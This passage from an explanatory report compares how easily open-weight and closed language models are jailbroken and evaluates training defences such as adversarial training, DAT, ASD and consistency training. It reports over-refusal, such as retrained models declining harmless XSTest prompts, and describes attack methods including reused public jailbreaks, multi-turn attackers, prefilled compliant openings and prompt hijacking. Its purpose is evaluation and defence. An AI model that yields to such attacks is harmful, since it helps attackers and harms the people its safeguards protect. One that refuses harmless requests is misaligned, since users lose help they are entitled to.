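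The leaderboard includes no open-weight models, but members of the same organisation had tested one two months earlier. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service rather than through direct access to its weights. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but each of their three attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every area they tested. The attack that took the least effort needed only control of the user's prompt and about 15 minutes of work, because it reused word for word a public jailbreak for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2.

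Fifteen minutes is close to the 10 that AISI needed to jailbreak the older of its two systems, also with a public attack. DeepSeek could have trained its new model to resist a jailbreak that people were already sharing, or blocked the jailbreak on its service. A developer can do both before it releases any weights, so DeepSeek's failure to do either reflects a lack of effort.

A ranking of 55 models by F5, a company that sells network security products, also mixes open and closed models. *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gives Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra a security score of 83.68, where higher is better. The only models that scored higher were three from Anthropic, and the current flagship models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all scored lower. GLM-5.2 scored 46.58 and the closed Grok 4.3 only 16.25. F5 and FAR.AI used very different methods, but both found Grok 4.3 weak, so that result probably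 doesn't depend on one organization's choice of attacks.

### Three Claude models, three success rates

Robustness can vary even among closed models from one company. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. An AI attacker tried each request with a single rewording and with an attack that kept revising the wording in response to the model's answers. Five AI judges from different companies read the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four judges confirmed.

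| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, revised wording | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, single rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Attacks had the highest overall success rate on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, at three times the rate on Fable 5. Part of that difference arises because Fable 5 returned nothing in 44% of attempts, and an empty answer can't be harmful. Among attempts that got an answer, the revising attack worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8. The single rewording still worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on the others, so Fable 5.1 seems to have become weaker in at least one respect. Franco treats an empty answer as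 a refusal by the model, but someone testing through a provider's service can't easily tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

Franco also tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a newer AI model to write the attacks. A stronger attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is, and Franco considers the direction of the change more reliable than its size. Fable 5.1 improved in some areas, such as requests involving child safety, where the revising attack succeeded about half as often as it had on Fable 5.

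These low percentages are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI looked for a single attack that worked on most requests in an area, while Franco let the attacker tailor its wording to each request. Fable 5 can resist every reusable attack in FAR.AI's set and still give hundreds of harmful answers to an attacker who tries thousands of requests.

### Fixed attacks flatter a model

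Many benchmarks reuse the same published attacks for years. Developers can train on those attacks or similar ones, and a high score then shows only that the model resists attacks its developer already knew about. Franco also tried a set of long-known fixed attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, making nearly 47,000 attempts on each. The attacks succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5.

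A fixed attack can still work well while it is new. F5 describes one that researchers tried on 26 models from nine providers, and it succeeded 71.3% of the time on average. The rate was 47.5% for Anthropic's models and 91% for the Llama and Qwen families. The attack never adapted to the model, so it probably succeeded because it was new.

Attackers also have an advantage when they can hold a conversation with a model. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models for Cisco, the networking company. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then held longer conversations in which an AI attacker worked towards a harmful answer over several messages. The average success rate was 13.1% for single prompts and 64.2% for conversations. Open-weight models vary widely in robustness, with success rates in the longer conversations ranging from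 25.9% for Google's small Gemma 3 1B to 92.8% for Mistral Large 2.

The longer conversations also changed the ranking. In the single-prompt test, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (12.7%) than against Gemma 3 1B (15.3%), but in conversation Qwen's rate rose to 86.2%, higher than Gemma's. Chang and colleagues tested no closed models, so their results can't show whether longer conversations weaken closed models as much. Cisco sells the testing product they used, and it has an interest in showing that models need extra protection.

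*AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (July 2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned from Superagent, tested those three open-weight models and the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 against the same adaptive attacker. On published jailbreak tests, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 scored 100 out of 100, Nemotron 3 Ultra 99.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 93.5. Superagent then had GLM-5.2 invent new attacks on each model and learn from failed attempts. Across the two categories that concern harmful requests, these attacks succeeded in 2 of 24 cases against Opus 4.8, 10 of 24 against Nemotron 3 Ultra, 11 of 24 against Kimi K2.6 and 18 of 24 against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

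The samples are tiny, and the attacker chose different attacks for each model. In the "jailbreak" category, Nemotron 3 Ultra failed in 2 of 12 cases and Opus 4.8 in 1 of 12, which is no real difference. Superagent counted a case as a failure if harmful material appeared in the model's written reasoning, even when the final answer was a refusal. That rule makes sense where users can see the reasoning, but the provider of a closed model can hide or shorten it. Superagent also used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models under test, to help run the study and write it up.

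The gap in the adaptive tests is still wide enough to take seriously, especially for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But Opus 4.8 ran behind Anthropic's other safeguards, while the open-weight models had much less protection around them. Ubicloud thinks this difference is the most likely reason for the gap, but acknowledges that it didn't measure the cause.

### When the judge changes the result

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) gives another example of how much attack success rates depend on the judge. Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 prompts to each of seven open-weight models with between 3 billion and 14 billion weights. They first used a simple program that counted an answer as harmful unless it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest of the seven, with an attack success rate of 40.8%.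 When an AI judge assessed the same answers, the rate was 18.4%, and the model ranked second strongest.

Much of the difference arose because the program recognised refusals only if they contained straight apostrophes, and Llama 3.1 often wrote curly ones. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 supposed failures were refusals. Even the 18.4% includes partial answers with heavy caveats, and the AI judge rated only one of the 250 answers fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman haven't yet checked the AI judge against human ratings and call its results provisional.

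Franco's ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must call an answer harmful. Opus 4.8 has the highest attack success rate of the three Claude models if two votes are enough, but Fable 5.1 does if three or more are required. Of the answers the judges reviewed, one judge called 20% harmful and another 66.5%. A difference between an open-weight model's score in one study and a closed model's score in another could therefore be due more to the judges than to the models.

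Niloy and Rahaman also looked at whether larger models resist jailbreaks better. Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against Llama 3.2, which has 3 billion weights, and 62.0% of the time against Mistral 7B, which is more than twice its size. Across all seven models, larger ones tended to have lower success rates, with a rank correlation of −0.64. But with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would appear about 12% of the time even if size made no difference. The study provides no good evidence that size predicts robustness, but it doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship either. It also provides little evidence about models like GLM-5.2, which are far larger than any of the seven.

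### What a fair comparison would need

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change how the model responds to a given prompt. It can still make jailbreaks easier, because users can run the model without filters, try as often as they like and study the weights to find better prompts. These advantages don't depend on how well the model has learned to refuse. Open-weight models may also have learned to refuse less well, if their developers put less work into refusals.

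To compare how easily open-weight and closed models can be jailbroken, a tester would run models of similar ability without filters. The same attacker would have the same budget for each model and would adapt to its answers without seeing its weights. The same judges would assess the answers, and the tester would report empty answers separately. Repeating the test with access to the open model's weights would show how much that access helps an attacker who still uses only prompts.

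Matching the developers' safety effort would be harder, because companies seldom publish how much they spend on refusal training. One solution is to compare models from the same company. OpenAI makes both the open-weight gpt-oss and many closed models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini. A company may still prepare its open-weight models differently, but both kinds would draw on similar resources and expertise.

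| Test | Did it include both open-weight and closed models? | Did the closed models run without filters? | Did the attacks adapt to the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's jailbreak times | Yes | No | Yes, through human experts |
| CAISI's jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2 | Yes | No | No, apart from choosing the best public jailbreak for each model |
| Ubicloud's adaptive tests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Timm and colleagues | Closed only | No | No |
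| Franco | Closed only | Unclear | Yes, for one of the two attacks |
| Chang and colleagues | Open-weight only | Not applicable | Yes, in the longer conversations |

None of these tests meets all the conditions, though Ubicloud's comes closest. A better comparison may exist but be unpublished or little noticed. Until one appears, nobody can say with confidence how much of the gap between open-weight models and the best closed services comes from training.

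CAISI seems well placed to find out. It has already run closed American models with their filters off, though only to measure ability. It could compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, since it rates their hacking skills as similar, and AISI reached much the same conclusion on its own narrower hacking tasks. CAISI also has an automated attacker that adapts to its target, but so far it has reported using it only for hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to take over a model working for somebody else. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American models, which had their filters on.

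## Can resistance to jailbreaks be trained into the weights?

Training can make a model much harder to jailbreak, even without an external filter. In the strongest results from 2026, researchers' attacks succeeded on all 100 harmful requests they tested before the model was retrained. After retraining, the attacks succeeded on 14, and combining two training methods reduced that to 1. But the retrained models also refused most prompts in a test of harmless requests that look harmful. The researchers also used small open-weight models and a limited set of attacks.

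These experiments compare a model with an earlier version of itself, and neither version has a filter, so the difference in resistance to jailbreaks comes from the training. This avoids the main problem with comparing open-weight and closed products.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary refusal training shows a model harmful requests and teaches it to refuse them. Adversarial training also brings in an attacker. Before each round, researchers search for disguised versions of the requests that get past the current model, and the model then trains on what they found. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write this as a min-max objective. In simplified notation it is

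min<sub>*θ*</sub> average<sub>*x*</sub> [ max<sub>*x̃* in *A*(*x*)</sub> *H*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*, *x̃*) ].

Here *x* is a harmful request, and *A*(*x*) contains every disguised version of it that an attacker could write. *H* is the probability that a model with weights *θ* gives an answer that helps with *x* when it receives the version *x̃*. The inner "max" picks the disguise that works best. The outer "min" adjusts the weights so that even this disguise rarely works, on average over many requests.

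Suppose a request has three disguised versions, which obtain a harmful answer 2%, 10% and 60% of the time. The training objective counts only the 60% version, because an attacker would choose it. If training cuts that rate to 1%, the worst case becomes the 10% version, which the next round can target. But the same update might raise the 2% rate to 70%, making the model easier to break than before even though it resists the attack it was trained on. Researchers therefore search again for the most effective attack after each update.

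Nobody can check every possible wording of a request, so researchers replace the inner maximum with the best attack they can find in a limited time. They may therefore train and test a model without ever finding its weakest point.

Adversarial training began with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Language models are harder to train this way for two reasons. First, pixels can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can use calculus to find the most damaging changes, whereas text changes by whole tokens, so the attacker has to try many candidates. Second, a classifier produces a single label, while a language model writes a long answer and can start to go wrong at any token.

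### Attacks on text, embeddings and activations

HarmBench, a 2024 paper that introduced a collection of harmful requests for testing models, also describes training a model on attacks written as text. The training took a lot of compute because each attack required many trial runs.

Other researchers then searched embeddings instead, the lists of numbers a model converts each token into before processing it. Embeddings can change gradually, as pixels can, so calculus can guide the search. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as orders of magnitude more efficient. An altered embedding may not match any real text, but models that learned to withstand such changes also became more resistant to real prompts.

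Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway. Circuit breakers, also from 2024, do not require a search for attacks. This method trains the model to redirect activations associated with a harmful answer, which disrupts the answer as the model writes it.

Hu and colleagues tested these defences on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They used 100 harmful requests and five kinds of attack, and counted a defence as failing on a request if any of the attacks obtained a harmful answer. Latent adversarial training and circuit breakers each failed on 94 requests, and training with altered embeddings failed on 88. A method that mixed text and embedding attacks did better, failing on 77.

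The older defences worked against some attacks. Against circuit breakers, a search that used the model's weights succeeded on only 3% of requests, but natural-sounding prompts written by another AI model succeeded on 92%. The 92% matters more because an attacker needs only one method that works.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues think the older methods failed because of the examples they trained on. A model may learn to resist an elaborate string of nonsense and still answer the same request when someone rewords it in ordinary language. The usual training sets contain few harmful requests, and the search for attacks stays close to them, so it misses many of the ways to ask for the same thing in ordinary language.

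As Hu and colleagues frame it, developers want to lower a model's worst-case loss, averaged over all natural language, but can measure it only on their training prompts. This gap is separate from the problem of finding the worst attack near a given prompt. A better search for such attacks doesn't help with a kind of wording that the training set leaves out.

Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) trains models on jailbreak prompts written by a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, so they produce answers from prompts. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can also start from an answer and suggest prompts that might lead to it. Hu and colleagues used one to write 1,000 prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful request, and kept the 16 per kind that worked best on the model they were training. The diffusion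 model's prompts often worked on other models too, which suggests that they exploit something general about language rather than the quirks of one network.

The training then applies the embedding method to these prompts. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

average<sub>*x*</sub> [ max<sub>*δ*</sub> ( log *p*(harmful answer | *x* + *δ*) − log *p*(refusal | *x* + *δ*) ) ] + *λ* × drift.

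In this formula, *x* is a prompt from the diffusion model and *δ* is a change to the prompt's embeddings. The expression in round brackets is large when the model is likely to give the harmful answer and unlikely to refuse. The "max" finds the *δ* that makes this expression largest, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that maximum. The last term, weighted by *λ*, measures how far the model's answers to harmless prompts have moved from the original model's.

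Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the measured risk can be from the real one:

| real risk − risk on the diffusion model's prompts | ≤ 2*Mε*.

Here *M* is the maximum size of the loss, and *ε* measures how much the diffusion model's prompts differ, on average, from the natural prompts that would lead to the same harmful answers. *ε* is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they don't overlap. If losses run from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.05, the two risks differ by at most 0.1. If *ε* is 0.5, the bound is 1, which adds no information because losses in that range can never differ by more than 1.

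The bound is useful only if *ε* is small, and nobody can measure *ε* directly because the true distribution of natural language is unknown. *M* may also be large, since DAT's loss contains logarithms, whose magnitude grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. The bound explains why more realistic prompts should help, but it doesn't guarantee a particular model's level of safety.

The experiments support the explanation better than the bound does. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of diffusion prompts per kind of request from 1 to 16, the success rate of new diffusion prompts on Llama-3-8B fell from 54% to 22%. They also trained a model on the 16 least effective prompts per kind instead of the 16 most effective. After they adjusted for how often each model answered harmless requests, attacks succeeded on this model 61% of the time, more often than on the model trained with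 a single effective prompt per kind.

Training on diffusion prompts was not enough without the search over embeddings. New diffusion prompts succeeded only 23% of the time against a Llama model trained on such prompts alone, but random variations of a request succeeded on 88% of requests. With both parts, DAT reduced the number of requests on which at least one attack succeeded to 36 of 100 for Llama-3-8B and 18 of 100 for Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion weights. With the best older method that Hu and colleagues tested, the numbers were 77 and 75.

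### Adversarial Self-Distillation

Akhondzadeh and colleagues accept that DAT trains on better prompts, but they see a weakness in how it trains the model's responses. DAT makes one prepared refusal more likely and one prepared harmful answer less likely, but it doesn't cover most of the many other ways the model can begin to comply.

DAT's refusals show the effect. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sent 100 plain harmful requests to the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B, 1,000 times each. The model gave only 268 different answers in 100,000 attempts, and 99.7% of the time it gave the same one. The original model had given 99,699 different answers. DAT seems to have taught the model to repeat a stock sentence more than to refuse in general.

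Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD), which Akhondzadeh and colleagues published in October 2026, uses a model's own predictions to train it to resist jailbreaks. A model that answers a disguised harmful request will usually refuse the same request in plain words, so it already has the behaviour its developers want. ASD copies the model at the start of each round. One copy, the student, receives the disguised request and writes an answer. The other, the teacher, receives the plain request and the student's answer so far. At each token, training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

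To measure how far apart they are at a given token, ASD uses a standard quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

sum over tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) × log( *p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*) ),

where *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* is the teacher's. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the student continues a harmful answer with probability 0.9 and turns back with probability 0.1. The teacher, which sees the plain request, would continue with probability 0.2 and turn back with probability 0.8. The divergence is about 1.15. If training moves the student to 0.3 and 0.7, it falls to about 0.03.

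Because the student writes the answer, training corrects the mistakes the student currently makes. If the student has begun to comply, the teacher's probabilities show how to return to a refusal from that point. The method depends on a teacher that refuses reliably. For Llama-3-8B, Akhondzadeh and colleagues also gave the teacher an instruction stating that the request was harmful.

Each round starts with about 228,000 attack attempts on the newest version of the model. Against the original Qwen2.5-14B, 32,894 attempts succeeded, but by the fifth round only 11 did. The model also trains on harmless prompts, where student and teacher see the same text, to keep it from drifting from its original behaviour.

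### Recovery

The difference between the two methods matters most for recovery, a model's ability to return to refusing after its answer has begun to comply. Two models might each begin to comply with a harmful request once in 1,000 tries, with one always recovering and the other never recovering. The first would ultimately refuse every time, and the second 99.9% of the time. An ordinary test with 100 requests would have about a 90% chance of showing no difference between them.

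Suppose two models each refuse a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 from the first words of the answer. In the remaining case both begin to comply, but one recovers and refuses while the other continues. Anyone who controls how the answer begins, including anyone with the weights, can supply a compliant opening every time. The model that recovers will still always refuse, and the other will always comply. People without this control can also get a harmful answer from the model that never recovers if they repeat the request often enough.

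Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that if training never evaluates what a model does after some compliant opening, a model that always recovers from that opening can have exactly the same loss as one that never does. The two models' overall refusal rates differ by at most the probability of reaching that opening. The proof assumes that a model's behaviour at one point in an answer can vary independently of its behaviour elsewhere. Real networks use the same weights throughout, so learning to refuse at one point may carry over to others. The proof shows that such training doesn't guarantee recovery, but recovery could still develop as a side effect.

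A second result explains why ASD might do better. If *K* is the total divergence between student and teacher over the rest of the answer, their probabilities of recovering differ by at most √(*K*/2). With *K* at 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. This helps only if the teacher recovers, since a student could perfectly match a teacher that doesn't. ASD's training also takes several shortcuts that the proof doesn't cover.

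Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured recovery by having the retrained models continue the openings of harmful answers taken from the original models. After eight tokens of a compliant opening, the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B no longer refused directly, while the ASD version still did in a substantial share of cases. But the DAT version seldom complied. It mostly broke down, repeating one token or stopping early, which is of no use to an attacker.

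On Llama-3-8B, ASD was no better than DAT. After eight tokens, both versions complied 9% of the time, but DAT refused outright more often (16% against 6%). After 16 tokens, ASD complied slightly more often than DAT (13% against 11%). ASD therefore recovered better on only one of the two models, where it increased clear refusals more than it reduced compliance.

### What the two methods gain, and what they cost

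Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the original models, the older defences and both 2026 methods with the same attacks. They ran five kinds of attack on 100 harmful requests that ASD hadn't trained on, and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. For harmless requests they used XSTest, 250 safe prompts written to resemble dangerous ones, for example by using the word "kill" in an innocent sense. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

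| Model and training | Harmful requests broken, of 100 | Harmless prompts answered | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 84% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44 | 50% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14 | 31% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1 | 35% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100 | 80% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 96 | 53% | 61.9% |
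| Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | 98 | 79% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, DAT | 47 | 42% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, ASD | 8 | 44% | 63.3% |

The ASD version of Llama-3-8B was jailbroken far less often than the DAT version and answered slightly more harmless prompts. But on Qwen2.5-14B, ASD reduced the share of harmless prompts answered from 84% to 31%. The ASD version refused 68% of prompts that used a word with both a harmless and a violent meaning, up from 8% for the original model, and 64% of prompts that used violent words figuratively, up from 4%. ASD seems to have made the model more likely to refuse prompts with alarming words, as well as those with harmful intent.

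The 31% figure overstates the problem. XSTest consists of prompts likely to cause over-refusal, so the model would refuse a far smaller share of everyday requests. Also, nearly all of the ASD version's refusals on Qwen were indirect, and some contained useful help. When asked how to end a running Python program, the model called the request inappropriate and then gave the right commands. Customers would still find that annoying, and a developer would have trouble selling such a model.

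General knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who tested only for lost ability would miss most of the damage. The circuit-breaker model looks much better on harmless prompts, but Hu and colleagues point out that its training included XSTest, so its 79% result doesn't show how it would treat unfamiliar prompts.

The model needed training on harmless prompts to remain useful. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for a single round with and without them, using slightly different settings from the main experiment. With them, the model answered 76% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, but attacks still succeeded on 98 of the 100 harmful requests. Without them, attacks succeeded on only 1 request, which would tie for the best result in the study, but the model answered none of the harmless prompts.

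The number of training rounds also affects the balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. After three rounds of ASD, Llama-3-8B was jailbroken on 34 requests and answered 60% of harmless prompts, both better than DAT. After seven rounds, it was jailbroken on 8 requests and answered 44% of harmless prompts. A developer could stop early for a more helpful model, but it would be easier to jailbreak. Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how much weight DAT gave to changes in harmless answers.

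### Consistency training

ASD belongs to a wider group of methods that teach a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model much closer to what people use than Qwen2.5-14B or Llama-3-8B. They collected the model's own refusals of plain harmful requests and trained it to give the same refusals when a jailbreak surrounded the request. This method is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) because its inventors used it to stop irrelevant hints from biasing a model's answers.

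On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. On a second set of jailbreaks, which people had checked by hand, it fell from 47.2% to 8.4%. These are large improvements for training on about a thousand examples. Here too, though, the model answered fewer harmless prompts. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on XSTest, and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another set of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. To compare methods, Irpan and colleagues left out the usual training on harmless requests, and they expect adding it would help.

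Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to match its activations, rather than its words, on the plain and disguised versions of a request. It was much weaker than BCT against jailbreaks, with 52.2% still succeeding on ClearHarm, but the model answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. BCT's results also varied between models. After BCT, attacks on ClearHarm still succeeded 33.7% of the time on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B, compared with 2.1% on the older and smaller Gemma 2 2B.

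The attacks in these tests were fixed, and the models had trained on some of the same kinds of attack. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding test, training a separate AI attacker against each defended model and rewarding the attacker whenever it obtained a harmful answer. They compared BCT with a newer version. As in ASD, the model in this version writes its own answer to the disguised request, and a copy of the model that sees the plain request scores the answer token by token.

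Against fixed attacks, BCT and the newer method both worked almost perfectly on three small models from the Qwen and gpt-oss families. They differed more against the trained attacker, which succeeded on about 97% of harmful requests to the undefended models. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on roughly 12% after BCT and none after the newer method. On Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on 4% and 1%, respectively. Han and colleagues give two different averages for BCT, 13% in their summary and 5% in their results, so it is unclear how much worse BCT performed.

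On gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, the two methods resisted attacks about equally well, but BCT caused much more over-refusal and reduced the model's accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions. The newer method avoided most of this damage. Letting a model learn from its own answers therefore seems to help preserve its abilities, as it did in ASD. But Han and colleagues compared their method only with other consistency training, so their results don't show whether it works better than DAT or ordinary safety training.

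### Does reasoning about safety help?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have tried to use this for safety. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason about written safety rules before deciding whether to help. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes the broader hope that a model with time to deliberate will make better safety decisions. A jailbreak that hides the purpose of a request might fail if the model first works out that purpose.

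*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports a test of two small models against an AI attacker that revised its prompts after each failure. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack succeeded 68% of the time after ordinary instruction training and 18% after deliberative alignment. On Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate fell only from 88% to 68%. The models with deliberative alignment had learned from larger reasoning models, so some of the improvement may come from better teachers rather than from training on safety rules. The smaller improvement on Llama may mean that the method needs a model that can reason well, but two models from different families are too few to establish that.

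Models can also learn to reason about the wrong features of a prompt. For example, a model that has seen many jailbreaks with similar wording may learn to refuse that wording without considering what the user wants. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tries to train away such shortcuts in reasoning models with 7 billion weights. Across three kinds of attack, adding the method to supervised fine-tuning cut the average success rate from 17.3% to 8.3%, and adding it to reinforcement learning cut the rate from 7.3% to 2.3%. Only the version with reinforcement learning had a lower rate than RealSafe-R1, an existing safety-reasoning model, whose rate was 6.3%.

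Written reasoning gives an attacker another place to interfere, as Anthropic's testers did with GLM-5.3. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a defence that may help. After activation consistency training (ACT), reasoning models still changed course and refused when researchers replaced their reasoning with compliant reasoning from an undefended model. This compliant opening was much longer than the 16 tokens used in the tests of ASD.

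The same study tested five reasoning models and found that ACT withstood adaptive attacks better than BCT. Irpan and colleagues had found BCT more effective on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they used fixed attacks and turned off the model's reasoning. Both findings could be right, and it is too early to say which method is better.

### Later training can weaken resistance

Resistance can also decline during development without anyone trying to remove it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The stages were, in order, pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

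The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests that each attack broke within ten tries.

| Version of Tulu 3 | Search using the weights | AI attacker that revises prompts | Ready-made disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

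Supervised fine-tuning gave the model most of its resistance to jailbreaks, but the two later stages removed much of it. The final version, which is the one developers normally release, was far easier to jailbreak than the fine-tuned one. The decline most helped the attack that needed the least computing power, which used ready-made disguises. It took about half as much computing power to break 50% of requests on the final version as on the fine-tuned one.

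Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the preference training contained too few attacks and that rewarding only checkable answers made careful refusals less of a priority. Tulu 3 is a single family of models, and another developer could keep harmful requests in the later stages to prevent the decline. Developers still have good reason to retest resistance after each stage, since a model that passes a jailbreak test midway through training may fail it at the end.

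Reinforcement learning aimed at safety had mixed effects. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with a version trained this way. The AI attacker succeeded on 75% of requests against the safety-trained version, down from 98% against the original, and ready-made disguises succeeded on 83%, down from 86%. But the search that used the weights succeeded on 67%, up from 36%. The safety training had used attacks in natural language, which may be why it didn't help against the strange text that such a search produces. DAT addresses the reverse problem, where models resist strange text but fail on natural language. Both problems matter for an open-weight model, because anyone can use its weights to search for attacks.

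### What small models and limited searches can't show

Failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists, as the two studies of DAT illustrate. Hu and colleagues reported that attacks succeeded on 18 of 100 requests against the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested the same published weights with the same five kinds of attack and succeeded on 44. On Llama-3-8B the number rose from 36 to 47. Most of the difference came from one attack, in which an AI model keeps rewriting the request. It never succeeded on the Qwen model in the first study, but it succeeded on 35 requests in the second, which used a more effective implementation. ASD's much lower numbers come from the group that invented it, and a better attack could raise them too.

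The tests of ASD included attacks that adapted to the model's answers, but none designed specifically to defeat ASD. Ehghaghi and colleagues recount how Milad Nasr and colleagues broke 12 recent defences in 2025 by designing attacks around each one. The attack success rate rose above 90%, after the original tests had put it near zero.

The reported success rate also depends on how researchers combine results from different attacks. Against the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B, the five attacks had an average success rate of about 11%, but at least one of them succeeded on 44% of requests. The average in *DeShortcut-Align* therefore can't be compared with the totals for DAT and ASD. The choice of judge also affects how effective a defence appears, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) warns.

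Some of the differences could also be due to chance. With 14 broken requests out of 100, the rate over a larger set of similar requests could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. They also chose to report the seventh round on Llama-3-8B because it had the fewest broken requests. The numbers after the ninth and tenth rounds were 14 and 16, so the reported 8 is probably partly due to chance.

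It is unclear whether the gains would carry over to larger models. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the effect of size depends on the attack. When they moved from the version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights to the one with 7 billion, the success rate of the search using the weights fell from 99% to 73%, but that of ready-made disguises fell only from 99% to 94%. Niloy and Rahaman found no good evidence that size predicts robustness among their seven models. A larger model may better understand what a disguised request is for, but it may also follow disguises that a small model can't understand.

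The requests in these tests were also less serious than the ones that worry governments. The 100 requests in the ASD study include writing a phishing email, giving betting tips and arguing that the Earth is flat. Small models often lack the knowledge to help with something like a biological weapon, so testing them can show whether they refuse but not how much danger their refusals prevent. The DAT and ASD tests also tried each prompt on its own, although Cisco's testers had far more success in longer conversations.

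Results from the most capable models suggest that training will reduce jailbreaks without ending them. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* concludes that the Claude models stand out for "their resistance to *framing*, not to search". A downloaded model has only its training to protect it against such a search, which can continue for as long as the attacker is willing to pay for computing time.

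## Could trained-in resistance replace external filters?

Trained-in resistance probably couldn't replace external filters on a closed service, at least with today's training methods. In Anthropic's tests, filters stopped most of the jailbreaks that got past a model's refusals, and later versions blocked very few ordinary requests. But skilled attackers have also jailbroken services that combine filters with refusal training. People who download an open-weight model don't have to run a filter, so its developer has to rely on training, whether or not it is an adequate substitute.

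### The case for filters

A filter has an easier job than the model it protects because it only has to decide whether to block. The model has to give good answers to almost any request, and training it to resist jailbreaks can make it refuse harmless ones, as the adversarial training methods of 2026 did. Developers can train a filter on as many jailbreaks as they like without changing any answer it lets through. They can also adjust how suspicious a conversation must look before the filter blocks it, and replace the filter when someone finds a way past it.

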